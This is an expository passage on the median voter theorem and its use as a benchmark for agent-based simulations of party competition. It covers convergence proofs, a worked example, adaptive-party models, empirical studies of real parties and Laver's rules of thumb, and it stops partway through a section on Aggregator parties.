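# The Median Voter Theorem as a Benchmark for Party Positions in Simulated Elections

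## What the median voter theorem says and how elections are simulated

The median voter theorem applies to choices that people can arrange along a single line, such as a tax rate or a left-right scale of policy. On that line, the position favoured by the median voter, the person with half the electorate on each side, cannot lose a majority vote against any other. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the theorem in 1948. Political scientists have since combined it with an older argument about competing shops to explain why two parties that want to win an election might offer voters nearly the same policies.

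People who simulate elections usually use agent-based models, programs in which individual voters and parties follow stated rules and the overall pattern results from their interaction. Modellers generally expect two vote-seeking parties in such a program to settle at the median voter's position, and they look for an explanation when the parties settle elsewhere. They disagree about how widely this expectation applies. Some hold that simulated parties should converge on the median, some that they should spread out, and some that only the average of the parties' positions should be at the centre. Much of the disagreement is about assumptions that the short version of the theorem leaves out.

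### The policy line

Each point on a line represents a policy, running from left-wing to right-wing. Each voter has an ideal point, which is the policy she likes best. Her preferences are single-peaked if, of any two policies on the same side of her ideal point, she always prefers the closer one. A graph of her satisfaction then rises to a single peak and falls on both sides. In *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, Osborne (1995) points out that this assumption imposes a good deal of structure, because it means that no voter ranks the middle of any three policies last.

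Single-peaked preferences do not determine how a voter ranks options on opposite sides of her ideal point. A voter with her ideal point at 0 must prefer 0.5 to 1, and −0.5 to −1, but she could prefer either −0.5 or +1 to the other. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, therefore distinguishes single-peaked preferences from the stronger case of Euclidean preferences, where a voter always prefers the option closer to her ideal point, whichever side it is on. Black's theorem requires only single-peaked preferences, while simulations that assign each voter to the nearest party assume Euclidean preferences.

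A convenient example is an electorate in which voters' positions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at zero, with distance measured in standard deviations. About 38% of these voters are within half a standard deviation of the centre, about 68% are within one, and fewer than 5% are more than two away.

### Two claims that share a name

Black wrote about committees voting on motions. Suppose five members must set the school-leaving age, which *Duncan Black*, Vlek's (2009) slides on the 1948 paper, lists among the cases likely to produce single-peaked preferences. Their ideal ages are 14, 15, 16, 18 and 18. If someone proposes 15 instead of 16, the member who wants 16 and the two who want 18 vote it down. If someone proposes 17 instead, the members who want 14, 15 and 16 vote it down. The argument works for any committee with single-peaked preferences. The median member and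 everyone above her prefer the median to any lower proposal, and she and everyone below her prefer it to any higher one. Each of these groups is a majority.

Miller states that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences and simple majority rule, the median ideal point beats every other position in a head-to-head vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, there are two middle ideal points, and every position from one to the other is unbeaten, though it may only tie with some rivals. In a large electorate, the gap between the two points is usually too small to matter.

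Black took the alternatives as given, and his theorem does not concern parties. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces the passage in which he wrote, "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions." A separate line of work explains where the alternatives come from.

That line of work begins with Hotelling (1929), *Stability in Competition*, an economics article about shops. Hotelling imagined customers spread evenly along a street, each buying wherever the price plus the cost of carrying the goods home is lowest. He argued that if one shop's location is fixed, a second shop that can choose its own will set up as close as it can to the first, on the side with more customers. He applied the same reasoning to American politics, where he saw Republicans and Democrats each making their platform as much like the other's as they could. The Democrats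 could move towards high tariffs without worrying about losing committed free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans.

In 1979 d'Aspremont, Jaskold Gabszewicz and Thisse showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that the "principle of minimum differentiation" based on Hotelling's article is invalid. But Hotelling's shops choose prices as well as locations, while parties in the political version choose only positions. The political version has its own short proof.

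Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, gave the parties a motive. In his theory politicians want the income, prestige and power of office, and they formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes. He set one party at 25 and the other at 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, with most voters massed in the middle, and argued that both would move to 50. (He also let extremist voters abstain and forbade parties to leap over each other, two complications that later versions often drop.)

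Both claims are now called the "median voter theorem". Hindmoor's *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* reports that political scientists use the name for the argument that vote-seeking parties move to the centre, and that they routinely link it to Downs. The two results are related, since parties move to the median because Black's theorem shows that it is unbeatable, but they differ in strength. Black's result compares given positions and assumes little beyond single-peaked preferences, while the Hotelling-Downs result is about how parties behave and requires a good deal more. It is clearer to keep the theorem's name for Black's result and to call the other one convergence.

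### Why two parties meet at the median

Put one party at a and the other at b, with a to the left of b. Everyone votes, and everyone votes for the nearer party. A voter exactly halfway between them, at (a + b)/2, is indifferent. Everyone to the left of that midpoint is closer to a, and everyone to the right is closer to b. Write F(x) for the fraction of voters whose ideal points lie at or below x. Then:

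- the left party's share of the vote is F((a + b)/2);
- the right party's share is 1 − F((a + b)/2).

The median is the point m where F(m) = 1/2, so the left party wins exactly when the midpoint falls to the right of m. In other words, the party nearer the median wins. Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues (2023) give a short proof in *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates*. If the median is at zero, the left party wins when a + b is positive. Since b − a is also positive, so is their product, b² − a², which means that b is farther from zero than a.

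Osborne finds the equilibrium, a pair of positions from which neither party gains by moving alone, by ruling out the alternatives. A party can always secure a tie by copying its rival's position, so the parties must tie in any equilibrium. They can tie away from the median m by taking the same position or by standing at equal distances on either side of m, but in both cases either party could move to m and win outright. That leaves both parties at m, which is an equilibrium because a party that moves in either direction ends up farther from m than its rival and loses.

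The proof covers parties with slightly different goals. When everybody votes, a party's vote count and vote share rise and fall together, and a share s against one rival means a lead of 2s − 1. Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, note that vote share, margin of victory and probability of winning all coincide under full participation, so the classical model cannot distinguish parties by which of these they pursue.

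### A worked example

If the electorate is standard normal, with party A at −0.5 and party B at +1, the midpoint between the parties is 0.25. About 59.9% of voters lie below 0.25, so A wins with 59.9% and B gets 40.1%.

B can win many more votes by moving towards A, because each step shifts the midpoint between them to the left. B does best just to the right of A's position of −0.5, where it wins nearly every voter above −0.5, or about 69% of the vote. On a continuous line B has no exact best reply, because it can always move closer to A, and its share drops to half if it lands exactly on −0.5. Simulations usually avoid this problem by letting parties move in small fixed steps or by trying a limited number of positions.

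With steps of 0.1, and each party in turn making the move that wins it the most votes, the contest runs like this:

| Move | A's position | B's position | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | +1.0 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| B moves | −0.5 | −0.4 | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| A moves | −0.3 | −0.4 | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| B moves | −0.3 | −0.2 | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| A moves | −0.1 | −0.2 | 56.0% | 44.0% |
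| B moves | −0.1 | 0.0 | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| A moves | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

After the last move, neither party can gain by moving again, since a step of 0.1 to either side would cut its share from 50% to 48%. The parties reached zero by overtaking each other, and the share won by overtaking shrank as they approached, from 67.4% for B's first jump to 52% for its last. The incentive to move closer is therefore weak near the median, which is a reason to expect parties near zero rather than exactly on it in a simulation with any randomness.

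In *Party Competition for Votes*, Miller (2004) lists some features of the end state besides party positions: very close elections, frequent changes of the party in power, and voters who do not much care which side wins because both offer the same thing.

### What the proof assumes

Each of the following assumptions does some work in the argument.

- There are two parties. Copying a rival then guarantees half the vote, a guarantee that disappears when a third party enters.
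- Policy lies on one line. With two or more issues there is usually no point that splits the electorate in half in every direction.
- Everyone votes. A party that moves inward keeps all the supporters behind it, as Hotelling's Democrats kept their free-traders.
- Every voter chooses the nearest party, with certainty. This is what places the dividing line at the midpoint.
- The parties know the voters' opinions, or at least know where the median is.
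- A party can move anywhere at no cost, including past its rival.
- Parties want nothing except to win. A party that also cared about policy might accept a lower chance of office for a platform it liked better.

The proof assumes that candidates can move freely, a condition that is easy to overlook. Börgers and colleagues also describe candidates who drift gradually in whichever direction gains votes and stop when they touch. These candidates meet, but not necessarily at the median. If A started at −0.5 and B at +1 and they moved at equal speeds, they would meet at 0.25, with A holding 59.9% of the vote throughout. B could then win by moving to the other side of A, nearer zero, and only the ban on passing prevents this. Two simulated parties can therefore converge on a position that the proof rules out.

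The number of assumptions depends on how finely one divides them. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists fifteen, including a single round of voting, a single constituency, plurality rule, and parties and voters who look no further than the next election. He argues that violating almost any of them is likely to produce some divergence, and that one should expect nonconvergence in general. Osborne's survey, however, identifies some conditions that can be relaxed without losing convergence. Both candidates still end at the median if they choose their positions one after the other, or whenever they like. Voters may also judge distance somewhat asymmetrically, as long as the asymmetry is limited.

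The theorem does not require a bell-shaped electorate, although Downs wrote that stable two-party government requires a distribution of voters roughly like a normal curve. In his model, parties move apart when the electorate is polarised because extremists can stay at home. If everyone votes, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Hotelling had already remarked that a varying density of customers would not change his conclusions in any essential way, and Wolf and Meir state the two-party result for any continuous distribution. The article by Börgers and colleagues includes an electorate with two peaks, near −1 and +1, and about a quarter as many voters at the centre as at either peak. Under full turnout, the unique equilibrium for two parties is still at zero, in the trough between the peaks.

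### Three targets in one place

Modellers often use the normal electorate because it is simple and looks plausible. Its drawback as a test is that the median, the mean (the average opinion) and the mode (the most common opinion) all lie at zero. If a run ends with both parties at zero, the result doesn't show which of the three they were moving toward.

A party that adopts the average opinion of the whole electorate takes the mean position, whether or not that wins votes. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the mean voter's preferred outcome is unbeatable under a 64% majority rule, in elections where candidates differ on several dimensions. A party that moves to where voters are most concentrated ends at the mode. Competing for a majority of all voters leads to the median.

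The mode, median and mean differ in an asymmetric electorate. Suppose voters are most concentrated at a fixed left-hand limit and their density falls exponentially to the right, again with a standard deviation of one. Measured from that limit, the mode is at 0, the median at about 0.69 and the mean at 1. Two parties that satisfy the assumptions above would meet at the median. The three measures differ less in the two-humped electorate, where the mean and median are both at zero and only the modes move out towards the humps.

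If a program draws 1,000 voters at random from a normal electorate, the sample's median will typically differ from zero by a few hundredths (its standard error, the usual size of such a difference, is about 0.04), and so will its mean. The two will usually lie about 0.02 apart, which is too close to show which one the parties were tracking unless the simulation has very little noise. It still makes sense to compare the parties with the median of the voters actually drawn.

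### The simulation loop

Election simulations of this kind differ in their details and share a basic cycle:

1. Draw the voters, giving each an ideal point from the chosen distribution.
2. Place the parties, often at random.
3. Hold a vote, with each voter supporting the nearest party.
4. Let one or more parties adjust their positions in response to the result.
5. Return to the vote, and repeat until the positions settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

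A run is one complete execution of the simulation, from the starting positions to the end. Laver and Sergenti's chapter *A Baseline ABM of Party Competition* describes the same cycle for contests among several parties: voters back the closest party, leaders adapt to the support they see, voters reconsider, and the process continues forever. Models commonly assume by default that everyone votes. The simulation study *Party Competition with Costly Voting* describes itself as departing from existing computational models on this point.

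*A computational model of spatial politics* (Campbell and Ackland, 2026) stores the electorate as a density on a fine grid instead of drawing individual voters. A party tries a small random shift from its present position, and the program recalculates its vote. The party keeps any shift that gains votes. It may also keep one that loses votes, with probability e^((V₂ − V₁)/T), where V₁ and V₂ are the votes before and after the shift and T is a constant that sets the volatility. Parties therefore accept small losses quite often but large ones rarely. With two parties and evenly spread voters, the parties converged. Their average distance from the centre over 2,000 steps was 0.068 when they could pass each other and 0.09 when they could not. Campbell and Ackland attribute the remaining distance to the volatility built into the method, which is consistent with the weak pull near the median in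 the worked example.

Modellers have the most freedom in choosing how candidates adjust their positions. Kim, Jeong and Baek (2022), in *Symmetric Nash equilibrium of political polarization in a two-party system*, pick a candidate at random, let it sample about a hundred positions, and move it to one that would win if the others stood still. *Replicating Electoral Success* (2024) uses a rule that requires much less calculation, in which candidates imitate the positions of previous winners. It proves that, with two candidates per election and uniformly distributed voters, any symmetric starting distribution of candidates concentrates at the centre over time. Candidates can therefore converge without calculating a best reply. The equilibrium proof does not guarantee this convergence, because it shows where two parties would have no reason to move, but not whether a particular adjustment rule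 will take them there.

### A benchmark and not a forecast

The prediction that parties converge has often been wrong for real parties. Grofman cites American states with one senator from each party, where both senators answer to the same electorate but can have hugely different voting records. Wolf and Meir call divergence the recurrent empirical finding and list studies of the House and the Senate that document it.

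Used as a benchmark, the theorem gives the result to expect under the simplest assumptions alone, so that other results can be compared with it. Kim and colleagues describe the convergence of real parties as a working hypothesis rather than a mathematical statement, because the assumptions hold only approximately in reality. In a simulation they can hold exactly, because the modeller writes them into the code. If a two-party program satisfies all of them and the parties still stay well away from the median, the cause must be in the program itself: a coding error, too much noise, too short a run, or an adjustment rule that cannot find the winning move. The plain two-party case is therefore a sensible first check, and Campbell and Ackland report it before they add abstention and party activists.

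After that check, a modeller can change one assumption and attribute the new distance from the median to that change. Wolf and Meir do this mathematically rather than by simulation. Their paper sets out what they call "The Hotelling–Downs Benchmark", drops the assumption of full participation by making voting costly, and then studies how far apart the two candidates stand in equilibrium. If a modeller instead introduces abstention, a third party and a new adjustment rule all at once, the parties may well end up at −0.8 and +0.8, but the modeller cannot tell from the benchmark which of the three changes moved them.

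The median voter theorem is more like the frictionless surface in a physics problem than like Newtonian mechanics. Few people expect to find a frictionless surface, but an engineer can measure the effect of friction by comparing actual motion with the motion predicted without it. The forum post that reproduces Black's text defends the theorem by comparing it to Newtonian mechanics, which physics courses teach first even though quantum mechanics has superseded it. That comparison is too favorable, because Newton's laws are very nearly right for everyday objects, whereas two actual parties may be far from the median.

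## The view that simulated parties should converge

Modellers can expect two simulated parties to converge without assuming that the parties are clever or well informed. The equilibrium proof assumes that each party has full knowledge of the voters, but a party that knows almost nothing can still end up at the median if voters can tell which platform they prefer and losing parties try new positions. This is the best argument for treating convergence as the default, because it means that a wide range of two-party simulations should produce it.

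### Finding the median by trial and error

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2005), in *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition*, prove a version of this claim for parties that follow two rules. The winning party keeps its platform for the next election. The losing party has at least a small chance of trying a platform it has never used, as long as any remain. If the platforms form a finite list on one line, preferences are single-peaked and everyone votes, the winning platform is certain to reach the median eventually.

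Under the two rules, the winner's distance from the median cannot grow. If a challenger happens to propose a platform closer to the median than the incumbent's, it wins, and its platform becomes the one to beat. If it proposes one farther away, it loses and the incumbent's platform stays in place.

Suppose voters follow the standard normal distribution and parties can choose any of the 41 positions from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1. The incumbent stands at +1, and each challenger picks a position at random. Nineteen of the 41 positions are closer to zero than +1 is, so the first challenger has a 46% chance of picking one that wins outright. Five positions lie within 0.2 of zero, and a challenger will pick one of them after about eight elections on average. From then on, the winning platform will never be more than 0.2 from the median. A challenger will pick exactly zero after 41 elections on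 average.

A challenger that knew every voter's opinion and always chose the position with the most votes would take just as long to get within 0.2 of zero. Its best reply to +1 is +0.9, the next challenger's best reply is +0.8, and so on, so the winner reaches +0.2 after eight elections and zero after ten. Knowing voters' opinions saves much time only between +0.2 and zero. Bendor and colleagues find more generally that better-informed challengers tend to reach the same outcome faster.

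The process depends on the voters, who choose accurately between the two platforms even though the parties are guessing. Bendor and colleagues show that the winning platform is still at or near the median most of the time if voters make mistakes or an incumbent abandons a winning platform, provided such lapses are rare enough.

Their proof does not cover the losing party. In the example, a challenger that keeps picking blindly will average about 1.0 from the centre, however long the simulation runs, while the incumbent stays at zero. Bendor and colleagues argue that a more sensible loser would keep moving too, because when both parties stand at the median, chance decides the election and the loser has a reason to try something else. They extend the argument to parties that care about office, votes and policy together, and that judge each result against expectations formed by earlier ones.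 Identical platforms then last only if the parties care about policy alone, since such parties get the same policy whether they win or lose and have no reason to be dissatisfied when they lose.

### Parties that search with polls

The losing party behaves differently in the simulation that started this line of work, presented in *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1992). Its parties use polls instead of full knowledge of the voters, and simple search procedures instead of perfect calculation. *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1993), a follow-up published in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 1998, describes the procedure in more detail.

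The program gives two parties random platforms and makes one of them the incumbent, whose platform stays fixed during the campaign. The challenger tries out variations on its own platform, polls voters about them, and adopts the one with the highest expected number of votes. Whichever party wins becomes the fixed incumbent, and the other begins a new search. The challenger searches in one of three ways:

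- In hill-climbing, it tests one nearby platform at a time and moves whenever the new one does better. Kollman and colleagues compare this to a party that fine-tunes its candidate's positions with polls and focus groups.
- In random search, it generates several nearby platforms and takes the best, like a party choosing its candidate from a group of volunteers.
- In a genetic algorithm, it works with a whole population of platforms, copying the successful ones more often, swapping sections between them and making occasional random changes. The comparison here is with an internal debate, in which rival candidates borrow each other's ideas and activists sometimes introduce a new one.

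All three methods led to similar results in the 1992 study, and Kollman and colleagues concluded that convergence depends little on how intelligent the parties are. They also found that a challenger facing many complicated issues might be unable to defeat a well-placed incumbent.

Neither the 1992 article nor its follow-up reports results for the simplest case, an election with a single issue. The evidence for that case is second-hand. Bendor and colleagues say Page told them in 1999 that office-seeking parties converged on the median when the program ran with one issue. They add that convergence can be proved for two of the three search methods if the list of platforms is finite, which makes the lack of a published result less of a concern.

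In this model both parties stay at the median, zero, once they get there. The challenger looks for the platform with the most votes, and against an incumbent at zero no platform does better than zero. If it loses on a coin toss, it searches again and finds nothing better. Bendor and colleagues' challenger moves because it lost, whether or not it could have done better. Both kinds of party want office and face the same voters on the same line, so a modeller who finds one party at zero and the other wandering should check which of these two rules the program uses before looking for a mistake.

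### Electoral landscapes

The follow-up study is a harder test because the parties compete on ten issues at once. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when there are several issues, a fully informed challenger can generally find a platform that beats the incumbent's, so there is no reason to expect the parties to settle anywhere. Kollman and colleagues wanted to know where parties with limited information would go, and how the pattern of voters' preferences would affect them.

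Each issue has nine positions, numbered 0 to 8, which makes about 3.5 billion possible platforms. There are 2,501 voters. Each has an ideal position on every issue and a strength of 0, 1 or 2, which measures how much she cares about it. A voter's satisfaction with a platform y is

u(y) = −Σ sᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is her ideal position on issue i, yᵢ is the platform's position and sᵢ is her strength. A platform one position away on an issue of strength 2 costs her 2 points, and a platform three positions away on an issue of strength 1 costs her 9. She votes for whichever party costs her less.

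Kollman and colleagues varied these preferences in two ways. Voters' ideal positions could be unrelated from one issue to the next ("uniform" ideologies), or each voter could have a base position and stay within one step of it on every issue ("consistent" ideologies). Strengths could be independent of positions, or could follow one of these patterns:

| Ideal position on an issue | Strength, centrist preferences | Strength, extremist preferences |
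|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 or 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |

Combining two types of ideology with three types of strength gives six electorates. A voter with extremist preferences is like an abortion or gun control activist, who has a strong view and votes on it. A voter with centrist preferences may hold an unusual opinion about arts funding, but does not let it affect her vote.

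The challenger polls 251 randomly chosen voters. Kollman and colleagues put the sampling error at about 5%, so the challenger sometimes mistakes a worse platform for a better one. A campaign lasts 40 units of search, which is enough to test only a tiny fraction of the available platforms.

Kollman and colleagues use the idea of an electoral landscape to explain the problem the challenger faces. Every possible platform is a point on a map, and its height is the share of the vote it would win against the present incumbent. An ellipse around each voter's ideal point encloses all the platforms she prefers to the incumbent's, so a platform's height is the proportion of voters whose ellipses contain it. When the incumbent changes its platform, the ellipses change and so does the landscape.

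On a single line, a hill-climbing party can't get stuck at a local peak in vote share. Suppose the incumbent stands at +1 in the normal electorate. A challenger gets 50% of the vote at −1, 69% at zero and 83% at +0.9. A challenger that starts on the other side, at +2, gets 7% there, 15% at +1.1, 50% at +1 and 83% at +0.9. In both cases the challenger gains votes at every step toward the only peak, which is right beside the incumbent on the side nearer the median. This holds for any shape of electorate if everyone votes for the nearer party.

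With ten issues, an electoral landscape can have many small peaks, where every nearby change loses votes even though a much better platform exists farther away. Kollman and colleagues measure ruggedness as the percentage of positions, excluding those at the ends of the scale, where neither one-step move on a single issue would gain votes, or neither would lose them. On a rugged landscape, a hill-climbing challenger often stops at a low peak and runs on that platform. Where it stops also depends more on where it started than on a smooth one.

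Landscapes were smoothest with centrist preferences. Voters with these preferences care most about issues on which they hold moderate views, so the ellipses cluster in the middle of the map and form one central peak. Extremist preferences create scattered high ground near the corners. Independent preferences, which combine ellipses of every shape, produced the most rugged landscapes, but only the differences between centrist preferences and the other two types were statistically significant.

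Kollman and colleagues' discussion of ideology is inconsistent with their measurements. They found smoother landscapes when voters' views line up across issues, and faster adaptation on smoother landscapes, but in their discussion they link consistent ideologies to more rugged landscapes and slower convergence. Their result for centrist preferences does not have this problem.

Ruggedness also affected which search method worked best. Genetic algorithms did comparatively well on rugged landscapes. Random search was the slowest method on a smooth landscape with one peak, but it often beat hill-climbing on a rugged one because it checks many neighbouring platforms before moving. But by the tenth election, all three kinds of party had moved about equally far from their starting platforms.

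### How close the parties came

By the fourth election, the winning platform in each of the six electorates was in the top 1% of all platforms for centrality. Centrality compares voters' total satisfaction with the median platform, which takes the median position on every issue, to their total satisfaction with a given platform. The median platform scores 1, and platforms far from the centre score much less.

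Reaching the top 1% of platforms is impressive for parties that can test so few, but it is a looser result than convergence in one dimension, because the top 1% of 3.5 billion platforms is about 35 million. The winning platforms often differed from the median on particular issues. The two parties also stayed some distance apart and kept moving around the central region without reaching an equilibrium. They ended up closer together, and closer to the centre, on smoother landscapes.

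The parties' central positions also do not show whether they were approaching the median or the strength-weighted mean of voters' ideal positions. The two nearly coincide in these six electorates because opinion is symmetric around position 4. Voters' dissatisfaction rises with the square of distance, so the weighted mean is the platform that satisfies them most in total. The distinction matters because Miller and Stadler (1994), in *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting*, found that two gradually adapting parties converged on the weighted mean when voters chose probabilistically.

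Challengers won almost every time in the first election, when they faced a random incumbent, but only about 25% of the time by the tenth. Kollman and colleagues attribute the decline to a flattening landscape, meaning that a small change of platform wins fewer votes as the parties approach the centre. A challenger with a short campaign and noisy polls therefore often fails to find a winning platform, whereas a fully informed challenger would not have this difficulty. The incumbents' growing advantage results from limited search and is not an assumption built into the model.

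The study shows that two parties with poor information move quickly to the centre and stay near it, but not that they meet. Bendor and colleagues also doubt that simulations in general can establish how adaptive parties behave, because each program needs a specific search rule and running three of the many plausible rules is not enough to generalise. Their own proof avoids this problem by assuming only that losers keep experimenting, and it supports the same conclusion about where winners end up on a single line.

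### Doing without polls, and without parties

The parties in Kollman and colleagues' model can poll voters. The computational model in Clough's *Still Converging?* (2008) has no polls, and its parties are uncertain how opinion is distributed. Voters are either sincere, supporting the party they like best, or strategic, taking into account which parties can win. Parties were less likely to converge when voters were strategic.

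This may be because a party without polls has to learn what voters think from election results, and strategic votes are a poor guide to opinion. If a voter at −1 deserts her favourite party for a stronger one at zero, her vote looks like support for the centre. With only two parties she would have no reason to do this, since voting for the party she likes less can only help it win. Clough's finding therefore applies mainly to contests with more than two parties, and is weaker evidence against the two-party benchmark.

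Ignorance among voters may be a more serious problem. Voters in Kollman and colleagues' model know both platforms perfectly, and in Bendor and colleagues' proof the voters weed out bad platforms. In *Adaptive Models and Electoral Instability*, de Marchi (1999) gave voters a finite amount of attention for politics and candidates a fixed budget for polling. His experiments produced a broader range of outcomes than the standard theory allows. Poorly informed parties can find the median if voters judge them accurately, but they may not find it if voters barely notice what they propose.

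Schreiber (2014), in *The Emergence of Parties*, dropped a different assumption, that two parties exist at the start. His agents belong to a political body and know very little. They repeatedly follow five simple rules for forming coalitions and adjusting the coalitions' platforms. These rules were enough to produce a two-party system and the median voter result, along with winning coalitions no larger than necessary and occasional party realignments.

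In an email about an early version of the model, Schreiber (1999) wrote that a winning coalition stays at its members' centre of gravity because it has achieved its objective, while the others shift their positions to attract members. This is close to the rule in Bendor and colleagues' proof, where winners stay put and losers search, and the similarity may explain why such different programs produce similar results. Coalitions that cared only about ideology all stayed at their own centres of gravity, so the simple rules lead to the median only if losing coalitions are willing to change their positions.

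### What real parties do

An obvious objection is that real parties do not sit at the median. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2002), in *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, tested this using votes cast by members of the US House of Representatives between 1946 and the mid-1990s. Democrats and Republicans tend to represent different kinds of district, so Lee and colleagues looked at seats that one party or the other had barely won. Chance largely decides such elections, so districts that narrowly chose a Democrat should resemble those that narrowly chose a Republican, and they did on many characteristics of the voting population.

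Democrats and Republicans who had barely won their districts voted very differently in Congress. In both parties, these narrow winners were no more moderate than colleagues who had won by a landslide. If both candidates had converged on the district's median voter, the winners would have voted alike whichever party they came from.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether competition moderates politicians even partly. A party that narrowly wins a seat is more likely to win it again next time. If candidates were compromising between their own views and the voters', this advantage would pull both parties' next candidates towards the favoured party's preferred policy. Otherwise, an earlier narrow win would affect later voting in Congress only by changing which party held the seat.

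Lee and colleagues estimated the gap between the parties in two ways. One estimate compared the narrow winners directly. The other used the previous narrow result to predict which party would hold the seat after the next election, and it is reliable only if candidates don't adjust their positions to their chances of winning. The two estimates were similar on several measures of voting records, which fits full divergence better than partial convergence, though the test could have missed a small amount of moderation.

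Their explanation is that politicians cannot make binding promises. A candidate may promise moderate policies, but once elected she has an incentive to do what she prefers, and voters who expect this will ignore the promise. The theorem assumes that candidates can commit to their positions, though the usual lists of its assumptions tend to leave this out. In a simulation, a party's position is both what it promises and what it would do in office, so voters always believe it. The House evidence therefore counts against convergence as a description of American legislators, but it does not show that parties should fail to converge in a simulation without this commitment problem.

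Evidence from party manifestos is more favourable to the median voter theorem. Lindvall, Rueda and Zhai studied the main centre-left and centre-right parties in twenty rich democracies, over more than 290 elections from 1965 to 2018. They asked whether parties use the previous election to learn where the median voter is. To estimate the median voter's position, they assumed that everyone had voted for the nearest party and that each party's voters were spread evenly between the midpoints separating it from its neighbours.

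Some election results allow a more certain estimate of the median voter's position than others. Suppose a left party, a centre party and a right party win 40%, 20% and 40%, and the estimated median lies in the middle of the centre party's territory. If the centre party's share falls to 5% and the other two divide its losses equally, the estimate stays the same but becomes less certain, because few voters are known to hold views in that range. If the centre party's share rises to 40%, the estimate becomes more certain.

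When the previous election had been informative, the main parties followed the median voter. On a scale from 0 to 100, at a moderately high level of certainty, a ten-point shift in the median was associated with a shift of a little over three points in the two parties' average position at the next election. Parties that had been farther from the median also moved farther towards it. When the previous election had been uninformative, neither relationship appeared. Greater certainty was also associated with a modestly smaller distance between the two parties, about one point less for every ten additional points of certainty.

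Lindvall and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. Parties want to win and also to carry out their own policies, so they follow the median voter when they can see clearly what they would lose by not doing so. They also cite earlier evidence that parties are more likely to change their policies after losing votes than after gaining them, which gives some support to the winners-stay, losers-search rule. But three points out of ten is a long way from convergence, and two parties can both follow the median voter while remaining far apart.

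The two studies are easier to reconcile once we notice that Lindvall and colleagues measure what parties promise, while Lee and colleagues measure how legislators vote after winning. Promises could respond to public opinion even if conduct in office did not. Parties also don't have to stand at the median for it to influence government. Warwick (2009) describes research by McDonald and Budge, who found that governments' left-right positions tend to match those of the median legislator's party.

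### Whether the benchmark needs to fit real parties

Defenders of the benchmark can accept all this evidence, because they expect convergence only where the simple assumptions hold, and those assumptions do not hold in the US House. On this view, a richer model should explain the distance between real parties. Fowler and Smirnov take this approach in *Dynamic Parties and Social Turnout*, starting from the observation that candidates' platforms differ significantly from the median voter's position and remain fairly stable.

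The reply works, but Bendor and colleagues' results limit the claims it supports. In one dimension, the expectation that the winning platform will end up at or near the median is very robust, because it holds whether challengers calculate, use polls or guess. Whether both parties end up there depends on what a party does after losing from a position it could not have improved.

Modellers who say the benchmark need not describe real elections cannot then use a converging simulation to explain them. Kollman and colleagues suggest that the moderation of parties in two-party systems may result as much from the structure of competition as from the moderation of voters, and that rugged landscapes may help to explain why American parties are reluctant to change their platforms. Both claims are about real parties. Lee and colleagues found that narrowly elected Democrats and Republicans voted no more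 moderately than those with safe majorities, which is evidence against the first claim.

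## The view that simulated parties should spread out

The argument for convergence is strongest when two parties compete on one policy dimension. When several parties compete, a party has no practical way to work out its best position, because that depends on where all its rivals stand, and they are moving too. The political scientist Michael Laver therefore built simulations in which parties follow rules of thumb. Where the parties end up depends on the rule, and under some rules they spread out across the electorate and stay there, even though nothing stops them from moving to the centre.

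### Four rules of thumb

Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, gave each party one of four rules for adjusting its position between votes:

- A Sticker keeps its starting position forever.
- An Aggregator works out the average position of its current supporters on each issue and moves there.
- A Hunter checks whether its last move gained votes. If so, it makes the same move again. If not, it turns and moves in a different direction.
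- A Predator checks whether it is the largest party. If so, it stays put. If not, it moves towards the party that is.

These rules require very little information. A Hunter needs only its own recent results, and an Aggregator needs only its supporters' opinions. The rules also resemble how some real parties behave. Lehrer and Schumacher (2018), in *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator*, compare Aggregators to Green parties that give their members a lot of control over policy, Hunters to vote-seeking parties without strong ideological roots, and Stickers to small religious parties in the Netherlands and Israel. Geyer and Mellacher (2024), in *Simulating Party Competition in Dynamic Voter Distributions*, suggest that a Predator could be a mainstream party that moves right to pursue a successful right-wing rival.

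Programs sometimes implement these rules differently under the same names. In Laver's *Party competition Ch6*, the code for one chapter of a later book, an Aggregator jumps to its supporters' average position, while Lehrer and Schumacher limit every party to 0.12 units per round. Laver's original Predator took a full step even when it was very close to the largest party, so it could overshoot that party's position repeatedly, whereas Geyer and Mellacher's Predators stop when they reach it.

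### Where Aggregators settle

Suppose two Aggregators start at −0.5 and +1 in the standard normal electorate. The midpoint between them is 0.25, so one party moves to the average position of voters below 0.25, which is −0.65, and the other moves to the average position of voters above it, which is 0.96. The midpoint is now about 0.16, and the few voters between 0.16 and 0.25 switch parties. The next averages are −0.70 and 0.90. Each round moves the midpoint a little over a third of the way to zero, and after ten rounds both parties are within 0.003 of their final positions, −0.80 and +0.80.

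They stop there because these are the average positions of the two halves of the electorate. For a party whose supporters lie between a and b, the average is

(φ(a) − φ(b)) / (F(b) − F(a)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve and F is the fraction of voters at or below a point. The upper half of the electorate runs from zero to infinity, which gives 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. With parties at −0.80 and +0.80, the midpoint is zero, so each party keeps exactly the supporters whose average it has adopted.

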